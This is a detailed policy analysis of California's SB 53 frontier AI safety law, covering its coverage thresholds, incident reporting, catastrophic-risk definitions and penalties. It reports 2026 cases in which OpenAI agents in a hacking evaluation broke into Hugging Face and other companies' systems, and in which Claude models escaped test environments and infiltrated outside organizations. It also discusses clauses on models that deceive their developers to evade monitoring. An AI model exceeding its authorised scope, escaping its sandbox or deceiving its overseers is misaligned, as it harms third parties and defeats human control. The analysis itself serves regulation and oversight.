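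Revenue is also a poor measure of what an AI laboratory can afford. A laboratory could raise $2 billion from investors, spend most of it on training frontier models, and have no product to sell. It could afford to write a safety framework, but the law would require little more of it than a contact page and incident reports. Such laboratories are the main companies that the revenue test excuses today.

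A better argument for the revenue test is that computing gets cheaper, so in a few years a modest company might cross 10^26 FLOP with an unremarkable model, and the test would spare it from having to write a catastrophic-risk framework. But the July text already addressed that problem by letting the Attorney General revise the definition.

### Who can update the definitions

The July 8 text allowed the Attorney General to adopt regulations redefining "large developer" by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The regulations had to reflect technological developments, the scientific literature, and accepted standards. The Attorney General had to consider thresholds used elsewhere, comments from interested groups, and how easily companies and outsiders could tell in advance who was covered. Staff believed the office could have replaced computing thresholds entirely with measures such as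 model capabilities.

The Attorney General could use this power to cover only "well-resourced" developers at the frontier, a limit advocates may have disliked. If the office concluded that smaller or less advanced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, it had to send the Legislature a proposal and wait for a new law. The Attorney General could therefore have updated the computing threshold for big companies but could not have extended the bill to a small firm like DeepSeek.

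The co-sponsors defended the power as a direct application of the Working Group report, which had urged policymakers to ensure they could both update a threshold's numbers and replace the measure itself. The Chamber of Commerce coalition said it appreciated the attempt at adaptability but objected to giving an office without subject-matter expertise "unfettered or unchecked authority" over whom the law covers. It suggested that a yearly review by a legislative oversight committee might work better. The word "unfettered" was unfair, given the limit on small developers and the list of factors, but the underlying objection is respectable because deciding whom a law covers is a large power to give the official who also enforces it.

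The staff summary of the September 2 text still includes the rulemaking power, so the September 5 floor amendments apparently removed it. Instead, the Department of Technology must assess recent developments and advise the Legislature on any changes needed to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Its first report is due by January 1, 2027, and it must report every year after that. The department must consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. It can recommend tests based on capabilities, but it can't change the definitions itself.

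Removing the Attorney General's power to adjust the 10^26 FLOP threshold may be the most consequential change to the bill's scope. In July, committee staff cited a projection that some models would use about 100 times as much training computing by 2026 as in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. If so, the threshold will cover more and more ordinary models. Staff also expected training to become more efficient, so that a model capable of catastrophic harm might need less computing than it does now. In that case, the threshold will miss some dangerous models. The Attorney General could have corrected for both problems, but now the legislature would have to pass a bill and the governor would have to sign it.

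An Attorney General friendly to industry could have used this power to raise the thresholds, so its removal was not purely a loss for advocates. Still, the co-sponsors had asked for the power, and they kept only a yearly report that legislators may ignore.

### The clause about computing clusters

Safety advocates probably did not concede a requirement on cloud providers, although two staff summaries make it look as if legislators cut one within three days. The summary of the September 2 text begins its list of requirements with a duty for operators of computing clusters to collect certain information about their customers. Computing clusters are the large groups of linked chips on which companies train models, and many developers rent them, so this duty would have extended SB 53 to cloud providers. The summary of the September 5 text does not mention it.

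SB 1047 would have required cluster operators to evaluate whether a customer intended to train a model that the bill covered, with penalties starting at $50,000 for a first offense and $100,000 for later ones. The July committee text of SB 53, which the committee printed in full, contains no such duty. The opening summary of the California Legislature's August 20 analysis doesn't mention one either. It describes the July 17 version as imposing reporting and auditing requirements on large developers, planning CalCompute and protecting whistleblowers.

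The September 2 summary most likely mentions a duty on cluster operators because staff reused an opening paragraph written for SB 1047. The duty doesn't appear again in the summary's list of major provisions or its cost estimates, and the summary contains other outdated material, such as the description of the penalty as unspecified. The appropriations committee could have added the duty at the end of August and the Assembly could have removed it on September 5, but that would have been strange, since the other known changes in that round made the bill narrower. If staff did reuse the paragraph, advocates lost the duty in the 2024 veto, along with the shutdown requirement and the release ban, and did not have it to concede in 2025.

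### Which companies count in 2026

The law took effect on January 1, 2026. Each company applies the law's definitions to itself, using its 2025 revenue to decide which tier it is in for 2026. The law does not name any companies, and it does not require developers to register or the state to publish a list.

In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic said it was among the companies the law would govern. It also named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as laboratories that had adopted safety practices similar to the ones the bill requires. All four almost certainly pass the revenue test, which counts the revenue of Google DeepMind's parent company. They are the obvious candidates for the upper tier, but Anthropic's list only illustrated industry practice and has no legal weight, and other companies may well qualify.

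Committee staff listed OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of frontier models in 2025. They used "frontier" loosely, to mean the most advanced models of the day. A model could be on their list without having used 10^26 FLOP, so the list doesn't establish which companies the law covers.

Outsiders cannot easily check which companies and models the bill covers, because coverage depends on how much computing a model took, and the transparency report does not have to state that number. It is even harder to tell which companies, if any, are in the lower tier. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue could be in it without the public knowing, at least until it released a model and published the seven required facts.

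## How did the duty to report dangerous incidents change?

Under the September text, frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. The 15-day deadline was already in the July 8 text, the first version of SB 53 with any reporting duty, and no later version changed it. Advocates therefore did not trade the 72-hour deadline in other bills for 15 days, at least not in 2025.

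The 72-hour deadline is in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, and in New York's RAISE Act. The Future of Privacy Forum writes that SB 53 "lengthens reporting timelines to 15 days", which is true only in comparison with SB 1047.

In July, the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that RAISE required much faster reporting and asked whether an effective response might need prompter reports. Wiener agreed to add a 24-hour deadline for emergencies but did not change the general deadline. The co-sponsors' July letter praises the reporting system but does not mention the deadline.

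Industry didn't get the deadline changed either. The Chamber of Commerce coalition complained in July and September that a developer might not know all the facts within 15 days. The September text lets a developer file an amended report when it learns more, which seems a sufficient answer. The first report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, so a company can write it long before it finishes investigating.

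### Which events a developer must report

The advocates accepted a narrower definition of critical safety incidents. The July 8 text listed four kinds. The committee's amendments added a fifth, the first time a model crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds. The September text removed the fifth and added new conditions to three of the others.

| Event | July committee text | September text |
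|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them | Reportable | Reportable only if death or bodily injury results |
| The developer loses control of a model | Reportable if this causes death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property | Reportable only if this causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior | Reportable | Reportable only if the manner shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
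| A model reaches one of the developer's thresholds for dangerous capability or catastrophic risk for the first time | Reportable | Not reportable |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | Reportable | Reportable, under a narrower definition of catastrophic risk |

In their September analysis, the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the change as limiting some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". That turns a system that would mostly have produced warnings into one that mostly produces accident reports. The analysis still repeats a July sentence predicting that reporting will catch potential harms before they grow into catastrophes. Similarly, the findings at the start of the signed law say that timely reporting will help the government respond if frontier models develop advanced capabilities that may threaten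 the public, but only the threshold clause required developers to report new capabilities as such.

There is a decent case for some narrowing. The July wording set no minimum level of seriousness for incidents involving model weights or property. An engineer who opened a weights file without the right permission could technically have caused a critical safety incident, and so, arguably, could a model that slipped its restrictions and deleted one customer's spreadsheet. A state office that receives many reports like that will stop reading them closely. The Chamber of Commerce coalition had asked in July for the bill to "eliminate vague triggers", and some of the triggers were loosely worded.

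But the drafters could have excluded trivial cases by setting a minimum sum for damage or covering only substantial thefts. They set a similar threshold for deception, which counts if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if someone is injured, which is a poor measure of how dangerous either event is. A thief could copy a company's most capable model, for example, without injuring anyone.

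The signed law, which the bill-tracking site GovBuddy reproduces, has a second definition of "critical safety incident" in its whistleblower chapter, where weight theft still counts if it leads to property damage or loss. The difference may be an oversight or a leftover from a draft that still covered property. The second definition helps determine which employees the law protects but does not add to what developers must report. Neither definition counts a loss of control that damages only property, although Future of Privacy Forum lists "major property damage" as enough.

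### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Two of the four kinds of incident in the signed law depend on its definition of catastrophic risk, which requires both a specified scale of harm and one of the listed ways a model can contribute to it. The Future of Privacy Forum explainer presents these requirements as if either were enough. Under that reading, any cyberattack by an unsupervised model would be a catastrophic risk, however little damage it threatened.

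The law kept the lower casualty figure of 50 that the committee had introduced in July, which made the required scale of harm easier to meet. But the September text counts only harm from a single incident, which made the scale harder to meet, because the July texts had counted harm from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Suppose a model running without supervision commits 40 thefts of $30 million each. Under the July wording, the thefts could form one scheme worth $1.2 billion. Under the signed law, each theft is probably a separate incident, and none comes near $1 billion. The trade groups had called the July wording contradictory because it named both single incidents and schemes.

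The rules on which risks count changed most for cyberattacks. The July texts separately defined "dangerous capability", which included the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The September text merged that term into the definition of catastrophic risk and counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to help it attack a hospital's computers, directs each stage itself, and 60 patients die or are seriously injured. The July texts would have covered that risk because the model assisted, but the signed law does not seem to, because people directed the attack.

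The drafters did not make the same change for weapons. Expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counts no matter how closely people direct the model. The trade groups argued that cyberattacks should be treated differently because ordinary software can also assist in them. They wanted the bill to follow the Working Group's standard of marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI models add beyond that of earlier technologies such as search engines. That is a fair reason not to count every kind of help, but the drafters could have counted only expert-level assistance with cyberattacks, as they did for weapons. Committee staff had warned that AI lowers the technical barriers for human attackers.

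The wording on other crimes also became narrower. The July 8 text covered crimes, including any serious or violent felony, that a model committed with "limited human intervention". The signed law lists murder, assault, extortion and theft, and applies only when there was no meaningful human involvement. It doesn't specify how much supervision is meaningful, so it is unclear whether starting an AI agent (a system that carries out many steps by itself) and checking on it once a day would count.

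The September text also excludes four things:

- **Public information.** A risk doesn't count if it comes from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model.
- **Federal activity.** Risks from lawful activity of the federal government don't count.
- **Other software.** Harm that a model causes in combination with other software doesn't count if the model did not materially contribute to it.
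- **Equity value.** A fall in the value of shares is not damage to or loss of property.

The exclusion for other software adds very little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution. The exclusion for lost equity value matters more. If a cyberattack costs a listed company $200 million in repairs and its market value falls by $3 billion, only the $200 million counts toward the $1 billion threshold. This is sensible in that share prices fall for many reasons, but it leaves out much of what the company's investors would regard as their loss.

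The exclusion for public information is the hardest to apply. A model that repeats a recipe from a public website adds no risk. But a model might gather public facts from a hundred scientific papers, fill in the gaps and explain the result to a beginner, producing a guide that may not exist anywhere else. The words "in a substantially similar form" suggest that the exclusion doesn't cover such a guide, though a developer could argue otherwise. Committee staff made much the same distinction when they compared models with search engines.

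Most of these exclusions match requests the Chamber of Commerce coalition made in July. Its letter suggested leaving out blackmail, theft by deception, publicly available data, nonmaterial contribution, cyber threats, and "federation operation" (presumably federal operations). The September text excludes public information, federal activity, and nonmaterial contribution, and drops cyberattacks directed by people, but it still covers extortion and theft.

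The advocates also kept the route that the Chamber of Progress disliked most, in which a model evades its developer's or user's control. The Chamber called this "highly abstract". Even the narrowed definition is broader than the one in RAISE, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, which compared the bills before New York's governor had acted on RAISE. Under that version of RAISE, harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, while SB 53 requires only a foreseeable and material risk.

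### The 24-hour rule

The advocates gained the emergency deadline in July and kept it. When an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours, and it must still send the state the ordinary report within 15 days. The July committee text required disclosure "as soon as practicable" and no later than 24 hours. The September text dropped "as soon as practicable", so a developer can now take the full 24 hours.

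The new definition of an incident weakened the rule more than that edit did, because the rule applies only to critical safety incidents. In the July version, the theft of model weights was itself an incident, so if the thieves seemed about to use them in an attack, the developer would have had 24 hours to warn someone. Under the signed law, neither a theft nor a loss of control is an incident until someone has died or been injured. Except in some cases of deception, the 24-hour deadline therefore starts only after someone has been harmed.

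In both of their analyses, committee staff illustrated the rule with a developer that detects that its model helped develop a bioweapon. The signed law doesn't clearly cover that case. On a literal reading, the discovery is not a critical safety incident if nobody has been hurt yet, because no catastrophic risk has materialized into harm, nobody stole the weights, and the developer has not lost control of the model. A court might read "harm" more broadly, and a company might call the police even if the law didn't require a report. The July text had nearly the same gap, though its clause on first threshold crossings might sometimes have filled it.

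The duty to report also covers the smallest developers, whom the July committee text had left out. This is a firmer gain, although they face no fines if they fail to report.

### From the Attorney General to Cal OES

The July texts required developers to send their reports to the Attorney General, who had to review them. The September text gave this work to Cal OES. The staff's September analysis notes the change but gives no reason for it, and it isn't clear who wanted it.

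In July, staff had already doubted whether the Attorney General was the right authority to respond quickly to an imminent threat. Cal OES coordinates the state's emergency response and has a cybersecurity center, so it is a more natural place to report a dangerous incident. The trade groups had also complained that the Attorney General lacked expertise, although they were discussing the power to redefine "large developer".

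The drawback is that the office that receives the reports no longer enforces the duty to file them. Only the Attorney General can sue a developer for failing to report. Under the July text, the Attorney General's staff would have seen which reports came in, when, and what was in them. Now Cal OES may send reports to appropriate state agencies but does not have to, and it must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. Whistleblowers still go to the Attorney General. An employee's complaint about a concealed incident and the company's account of it could therefore reach different offices, and the law does not require anyone to compare them.

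The law also gives Cal OES no power to investigate an incident or order a developer to act on one. The July version of the bill gave the Attorney General neither power, but that office could at least have gone to court over a false or missing report.

The September text added a way for developers to report under federal rules instead. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares it intends to follow the designated document complies with SB 53 by complying with that document, and violates SB 53 if it doesn't. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops qualifying. But the federal document doesn't have to provide for reports to California, so the state could enforce a reporting duty without receiving the reports. Staff thought the federal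 option might lay the groundwork for a national standard, which many companies say they would prefer.

### Stolen weights

If intruders copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the July committee text would have required the developer to report the theft to the Attorney General within 15 days of discovering it. The signed law does not require a report in that case.

If someone uses the stolen copy in November in an attack that injures one person, the theft has arguably "resulted in" bodily injury, and the developer has 15 days from discovering this to report it. But the developer can't see what thieves do with the model on their own computers, so it may never connect the injury with the theft. If it does, the state learns more than seven months after the company did that criminals have a dangerous model.

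A large developer must describe in its published framework how it protects unreleased weights. If it promises there to notify the authorities of any theft, it must keep that promise, but the law doesn't require it to make one. The change to theft reporting is probably the most damaging change to the list of incidents, because an early warning of theft would be the most useful to people outside the company, and theft is also what the company has the strongest commercial reasons to keep quiet about.

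### A first threshold crossing

Suppose a large developer defines a model as "high risk" if it could meaningfully help a beginner make a known biological weapon, and its internal tests show that a new model meets that definition. The July committee text would have required the developer to inform the Attorney General within 15 days, whether or not it planned to release the model. The signed law does not require an incident report in this case.

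The public will often still learn of the crossing from the developer's transparency report, and the state may also learn of it from the confidential summaries of internal-use risk, though later and probably with less detail. Some companies volunteered such information before the law existed. In their July analysis, committee staff quoted a Google document reporting that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "early warning alert threshold" for help with cyberattacks, and an April 2025 OpenAI document reporting that its models were close to a high-risk biological threshold.

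The advocates lost less on this clause than on stolen weights, because the July version was flawed. Developers would have chosen the thresholds that triggered their own reports, which gave them a reason to set those thresholds high or describe them vaguely. It was also unclear whether "for the first time" meant the first time for the company or for each model. If it meant the company, a developer would have had to report only once, however many high-risk models it went on to release.

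### The break-in at Hugging Face

The reporting duty faced its most public test in July 2026, when Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, disclosed on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that OpenAI revealed on July 21 that the agents were its own. They ran on two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, and had behaved in ways OpenAI did not anticipate during an internal evaluation. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers, according to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

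At an Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. He was almost certainly right about three of the four kinds of incident. Nobody reported a death or an injury, which the clauses on model weights and loss of control require. Nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion, so no catastrophic risk had materialized.

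The deception clause is less certain to apply. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Escaping from a test environment is not necessarily deception, and whether these agents deceived OpenAI depends on details of what they did. The clause exempts evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", but that exemption may not apply because this evaluation tested hacking skill, not whether models deceive their developer.

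If there was deception, the remaining question would be whether it showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". A lawyer arguing that it did could point out that an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control are two of the three routes to catastrophe in the definition. A lawyer for the company would reply that a break-in at a model-sharing website falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The law sets no baseline for measuring the increase. Snow's view is that of the office that receives the reports, but it does not bind a court.

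Under the July committee text, OpenAI would probably have had to report. That version covered any loss of control that caused damage to or loss of property, "tangible or intangible", with no minimum amount. Press reports collected by the AI Incident Database say that the agents also compromised a customer of a second company, Modal Labs, and several third-party accounts and services. The bill did not define "loss of control", and a lawyer could dispute whether a company has lost property when someone copies its secrets, since it still has them. But repairing systems after an intrusion costs money, so it would be hard to argue that none of the breached companies suffered damage.

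The 15 days would have run from the day OpenAI discovered the incident. That date could be disputed, because Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. If OpenAI discovered the incident no later than July 21, the report was due by August 5, and a 72-hour deadline would have expired by July 24. The AI Incident Database's news of the other victims dates from July 28, so under the shorter deadline OpenAI might have had to file before it knew the extent of the damage, and amend the report later.

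Both dates fall after OpenAI's public announcement, so a mandatory report would not have revealed the incident any sooner. It would have given the state a formal account from the company, with legal consequences if the account was false. But OpenAI announced the incident after the victim had gone public. If a future victim doesn't notice an intrusion or keeps it quiet, the public may depend on the developer to disclose it, and the signed law would let the developer stay silent as long as nobody was hurt. Wiener now says it was a mistake that the law did not cover the hack (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

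*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on August 25 that OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the proposal, which would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. In every version of SB 53, the reporting deadline runs from discovery, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents has less to report. The proposal would address that weakness, but a duty to monitor does not by itself change which events a developer must report, and the quoted passage doesn't propose restoring the property clause.

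Engadget adds that OpenAI opposed "the bill in 2024", which must mean SB 1047, because SB 53 did not exist until January 2025. The article also notes that Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had broken out of their test environments and infiltrated three outside organizations. Without an injury, the signed law's clause on loss of control does not require a report of these intrusions, but the bill's July 2025 wording would have required one if they damaged property.

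### What developers have filed in 2026

Cal OES accepts confidential reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of internal-use risk through its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. It is not publicly known how many incident reports it has received, if any. The reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, but this was not a September concession because the July committee text had the same exemption.

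Starting on January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report that combines the incidents it has reviewed and omits names. With so few frontier developers, it may be hard to say much about an incident without identifying the company. A report with no incidents could mean that nothing dangerous happened in 2026, or that what happened was like the break-in at Hugging Face, which Cal OES does not count.

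## How did the penalties change, and who can be fined?

A large frontier developer that fails to report a critical safety incident now risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million. Under the July committee text, the maximum for the same failure ranged from $10,000 to $10 million, depending on whether the company acted knowingly, put anyone in danger, or had done the same thing before. The September text replaced that scale with a single maximum.

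The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for the worst conduct but rose for most other violations. Committee staff summed up the change as a cut from $10 million to $1 million.

### The July scale

The July 8 text had two blanks where the amounts should have been, one for ordinary violations and one for violations that were "willful or reckless". The staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called these provisions vague, and Wiener agreed to replace them with three tiers:

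- **Up to $10,000** for an unknowing violation that created no material risk of death, serious physical injury or a catastrophic risk.
- **Up to $100,000** for a violation that was either knowing or dangerous in that sense, but not both.
- **Up to $1 million** for a violation that was both knowing and dangerous, and up to $10 million for each later violation of that kind.

A company also had a right to cure its first violation in the lowest tier. The Attorney General had to notify the company, which then had 30 days to fix the problem and avoid a fine. If the violation was a missing or late document, the company could cure it by publishing or submitting the document, however late. The staff's summary gives the impression that this grace period covered every violation in the lowest tier, but the bill limited it to the first.

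The July committee text did not define "knowing", and the definition could determine which penalty tier applied. Suppose a company releases a model without a transparency report because its lawyers wrongly concluded that the model didn't need one. The company knew it was publishing no report but did not know it was breaking the law. In their July letter, the Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that "knowingly" implies only awareness of one's own action, though they were discussing a different clause. On that reading, the company would have fallen into the $100,000 tier, with no right to cure.

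### The September text

The signed law sets a penalty "in an amount dependent upon the severity of the violation", up to $1 million per violation, with no right to cure. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* reproduces the clause as it now stands in the state's codes. It applies when a large frontier developer does one of four things:

- fails to publish or transmit a compliant document that the law requires
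- makes a false or misleading statement that the law prohibits
- fails to report an incident as required
- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework

The two legislative summaries of the September text each leave out one of these. The Privacy Committee's omits false statements, and the Senate floor analysis omits incident reports.

The new list of violations that can be fined is slightly narrower, because the July scale applied to any violation of the transparency chapter. For example, a developer that redacts a published document must still keep the unredacted version for five years, but discarding it early is not on the list. This is a small loss for the advocates, though the unredacted version is the one an investigator would most want to see.

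The law doesn't explain how to measure severity. The July scale used two factors, knowledge and danger, and a company could work out its maximum in advance. Now the Attorney General and the court must decide how much each factor matters and whether to consider others, such as the company's size or past record.

### Three violations under both texts

In the first case, a company publishes its transparency report ten days after it releases a model, because two departments each thought the other had posted it. The model is harmless, and this is the company's first violation. Under the July committee text, the company would have paid nothing because it had already corrected the violation by publishing the report. Under the signed law, it could in theory pay up to $1 million.

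In the second case, a company announces that it ran every test its framework requires, knowing that it skipped two. The model poses no material risk. The maximum fine was $100,000 under the July text and is $1 million under the September text. The September text also exempts statements made in good faith, but that exemption would not protect a company that knew its statement was false.

The third company's tests show that a new model could give expert-level help with a biological weapon. The company knowingly releases it without the safeguards its framework promises, a year after paying a penalty for doing the same with an earlier model. The maximum penalty in this case fell from $10 million to $1 million.

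| Violation by a large developer | July committee text | September text |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, no danger, first time | $10,000, or nothing if cured within 30 days | $1 million |
| Unknowing, no danger, repeated | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, no danger | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Unknowing, dangerous | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
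| Knowing and dangerous, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

These are maximums, and the increase at the top of the table is smaller in practice than it looks. The law ties the amount to severity, so a court is very unlikely to fine anyone $1 million for a report that was ten days late. The increase in the middle rows matters more, because lying about safety testing is serious even if nobody was in danger, and $100,000 would have been a trivial fine for it.

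The concession is the lower maximum fine in the last row. That fine would rarely apply, since a company would have to knowingly endanger people and get caught twice, and the legislature might well rewrite the law after the first time. But a higher maximum would be most useful here, because a repeat offender has already shown that the first fine did not deter it. Newsom wrote in his veto message on SB 1047 that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", and the July penalties fit that description better than the September ones do.

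The $1 million maximum applies to each violation and does not limit the total a company might owe. Neither text defined what counts as a single violation, so the total could depend heavily on how a court counts. Suppose a developer's framework promises a weekly security check and the developer skips ten. The maximum is $1 million if that is one violation and $10 million if each missed check counts separately. One episode can also break several rules, as when a company ignores its framework and then says publicly that it followed it.

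### The objection about paperwork

In July, before the bill contained any right to cure, the trade groups asked for one of at least 60 days. The committee gave them 30 days, for a first minor violation only, and the September text removed it. In a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted in September, the groups complained that the bill now imposed "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error". They asked again for 60 days and for enforcement to focus on material failures. The committee lists the lower maximum fine among the changes made to answer the opposition, but the opposition lost the right to cure it had gained.

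Penalties are capped at $1 million and must match the severity of the violation. The companies that can be fined earn more than $500 million a year, so they can afford staff to track deadlines. Anthropic told the legislature that the bill would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies already follow, and a company that already publishes a system card with every model is unlikely to forget one.

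But the objection has some merit. The penalty clause covers any failure to publish a "compliant document", and a report that omits one required fact, such as the languages a model supports, is arguably not compliant. The law doesn't exempt trivial omissions, so companies have to rely on the Attorney General's good sense. The July scale handled this better by capping fines for harmless mistakes at $10,000. Restoring that scale would have met much of the trade groups' complaint, but they did not ask for it in the parts of their September letter that the committee reprinted.

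A 60-day right to cure would have caused problems, especially for incident reports. Suppose a developer discovers an incident on March 1 and, through an honest mistake, misses the March 16 deadline. The Attorney General hears about it from someone else and notifies the company on June 1. The company could then file as late as July 31, five months after the discovery, and pay no fine. The July committee text had a milder version of this flaw, because its 30-day cure period would have ended on July 1. The flaw would have applied only to a first, unknowing violation that created no material danger, but outsiders can't always tell whether an incident was dangerous until they have read the report.

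Publishing late also doesn't fully cure a missing transparency report. The law requires the report by the time of release so that people can read about the risks when they start using the model. A short cure period for omissions that don't affect safety, with none for incident reports, would have addressed most of the trade groups' concern with little harm to the public. No 2025 version of the bill took that approach.

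### How much is $1 million to these companies?

The state can fine only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates. For a company just over that threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, or about 17 and a half hours of revenue. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, it is 0.02 percent, or less than two hours.

It is more useful to compare the fine with what a company could gain by breaking its commitments. Suppose the $5 billion company expects a new model to raise its revenue by 10 percent, and its framework requires another week of safety testing before release. Waiting costs it about $9.6 million in revenue. A company that thought only about money would skip the testing, because the maximum fine for that violation is about a tenth of that amount, and the company would have to pay only if the Attorney General found out, sued and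 won.

Restoring the July scale would not have changed that calculation for a first offense, since the July maximum was also $1 million or less. It would have changed it for a repeat offender, because a $10 million fine is slightly more than the cost of waiting. SB 1047 would have capped the fine for a first offense at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $20 million for a model that took $200 million of computing. The advocates lost that link between the fine and the size of the project with the 2024 veto, not in the 2025 negotiations.

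A violation would hurt an AI company beyond the fine, because customers, investors and other regulators would notice if a court found that it had broken its published safety commitments. Companies that sell to banks and governments have particular reasons to avoid that. It is hard to say how strong this pressure is, and it depends on someone bringing a case.

### Frontier developers that the state can't fine

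The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. The statute, which GovBuddy reproduces in full, contains no civil penalty for a smaller frontier developer that ignores its basic duties.

Under the July committee text, the state could have fined a company with $300 million in revenue up to $10 million for a repeated knowing and dangerous violation. The signed law does not let the Attorney General seek a penalty from that company, even if it hides an incident in which its model killed someone. For companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, removing the penalties was a bigger concession than lowering the maximum fine. For companies below $100 million, the advocates gained duties but no penalties for violating them.

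Committee staff described the smaller developers as "subject to" baseline requirements without mentioning that the state could not fine them for violations. Nobody has publicly explained whether the drafters intended this exemption from fines. They may have wanted to spare smaller companies, or they may have limited the penalty clause to large developers before adding the lower tier and not updated it. The first seems more likely because the clause on false statements treats the two groups separately, which suggests the drafters were paying attention to each group's obligations.

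### Who can go to court

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, as was the case in every version of the bill that included them. Competitors, customers and advocacy groups, including the bill's co-sponsors, can't. In 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, alleged that an OpenAI release violated SB 53, which OpenAI disputed. Such a group can publish its evidence and urge the Attorney General to act.

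According to the California Legislature's final Senate floor analysis, the Attorney General's Department of Justice expected to need eight positions, including attorneys, analysts and IT specialists, as well as outside consultants, and said it could carry out the bill only with additional funding. The estimate predates the September amendments and included reviewing incident reports, which Cal OES now does, so the real need is probably smaller. Still, a handful of staff would have to take on some of the richest companies in the world, in cases worth $1 million per violation.

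The law's transparency chapter lets the Attorney General seek only fines. SB 1047 would also have let the office seek court orders, such as one requiring a developer to stop what it was doing. None of the 2025 texts of SB 53 allowed court orders for the transparency duties, so their absence was not a concession.

A covered employee whose company retaliates can sue under the whistleblower chapter, ask the court for a temporary order, and recover attorney's fees if the suit succeeds. Employees can sue frontier developers of any size, so these suits are the main legal risk the act creates for smaller developers. The Senate floor analysis noted that the bill did not clearly specify which state body should enforce these protections.

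The act gives people injured by a model no new right to sue. They keep any claims they already had, because the act adds to existing law without limiting its remedies.

### New York's penalties

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency requirements and up to $30 million for repeat violations. It also set a penalty of $10,000 for each violation of its whistleblower rules, while SB 53 has no state fine for whistleblower violations. California's committee staff used these figures in both July and September, and SB 53's $1 million penalty looks very low by comparison.

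The gap narrowed when Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to lower the maximums to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The maximum for a first violation is therefore the same in both states, and only New York sets a higher one for repeat violations. That makes it harder to argue that California's advocates could have kept the $10 million figure by holding out longer, since New York's legislature had passed the same amount for a first violation and still didn't get it into law.

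## What did developers no longer have to publish, and which workers lost protection?

The Attorney General can fine a large frontier developer for violating its own framework, but only if the framework contains commitments specific enough to violate. Between July and September, the drafters reduced what developers had to publish and made one kind of risk assessment confidential. They also reduced the number of people protected when reporting that a company was hiding a danger.

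### From protocol to framework

The July committee text and the signed law each list ten topics that a developer's safety document must cover, but the signed law renames that document and changes several of the topics a good deal. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed the July list, and GovBuddy reproduces the final one.

| Topic | July safety and security protocol | September frontier AI framework |
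|---|---|---|
| Danger thresholds | The thresholds, how the developer will test for them, and what it will do when a model reaches each one | How the developer approaches defining and assessing thresholds, and applying safeguards based on the results |
| Testing procedures | The procedures themselves, covering malfunction, misuse and escape from control | No separate topic |
| Reproducibility | How far outsiders could reproduce the developer's assessments | Nothing |
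| Models left out | Which models the protocol covers, and how the developer excludes others | Nothing |
| Incidents | Monitoring, whom the developer will notify and when, and whether it can promptly shut its models down | How the developer approaches identifying and responding to incidents |
| Outside standards | Nothing | How the developer approaches using national and international standards and industry best practices |
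| Internal governance | Nothing | How the developer approaches making sure its staff carry out the framework |

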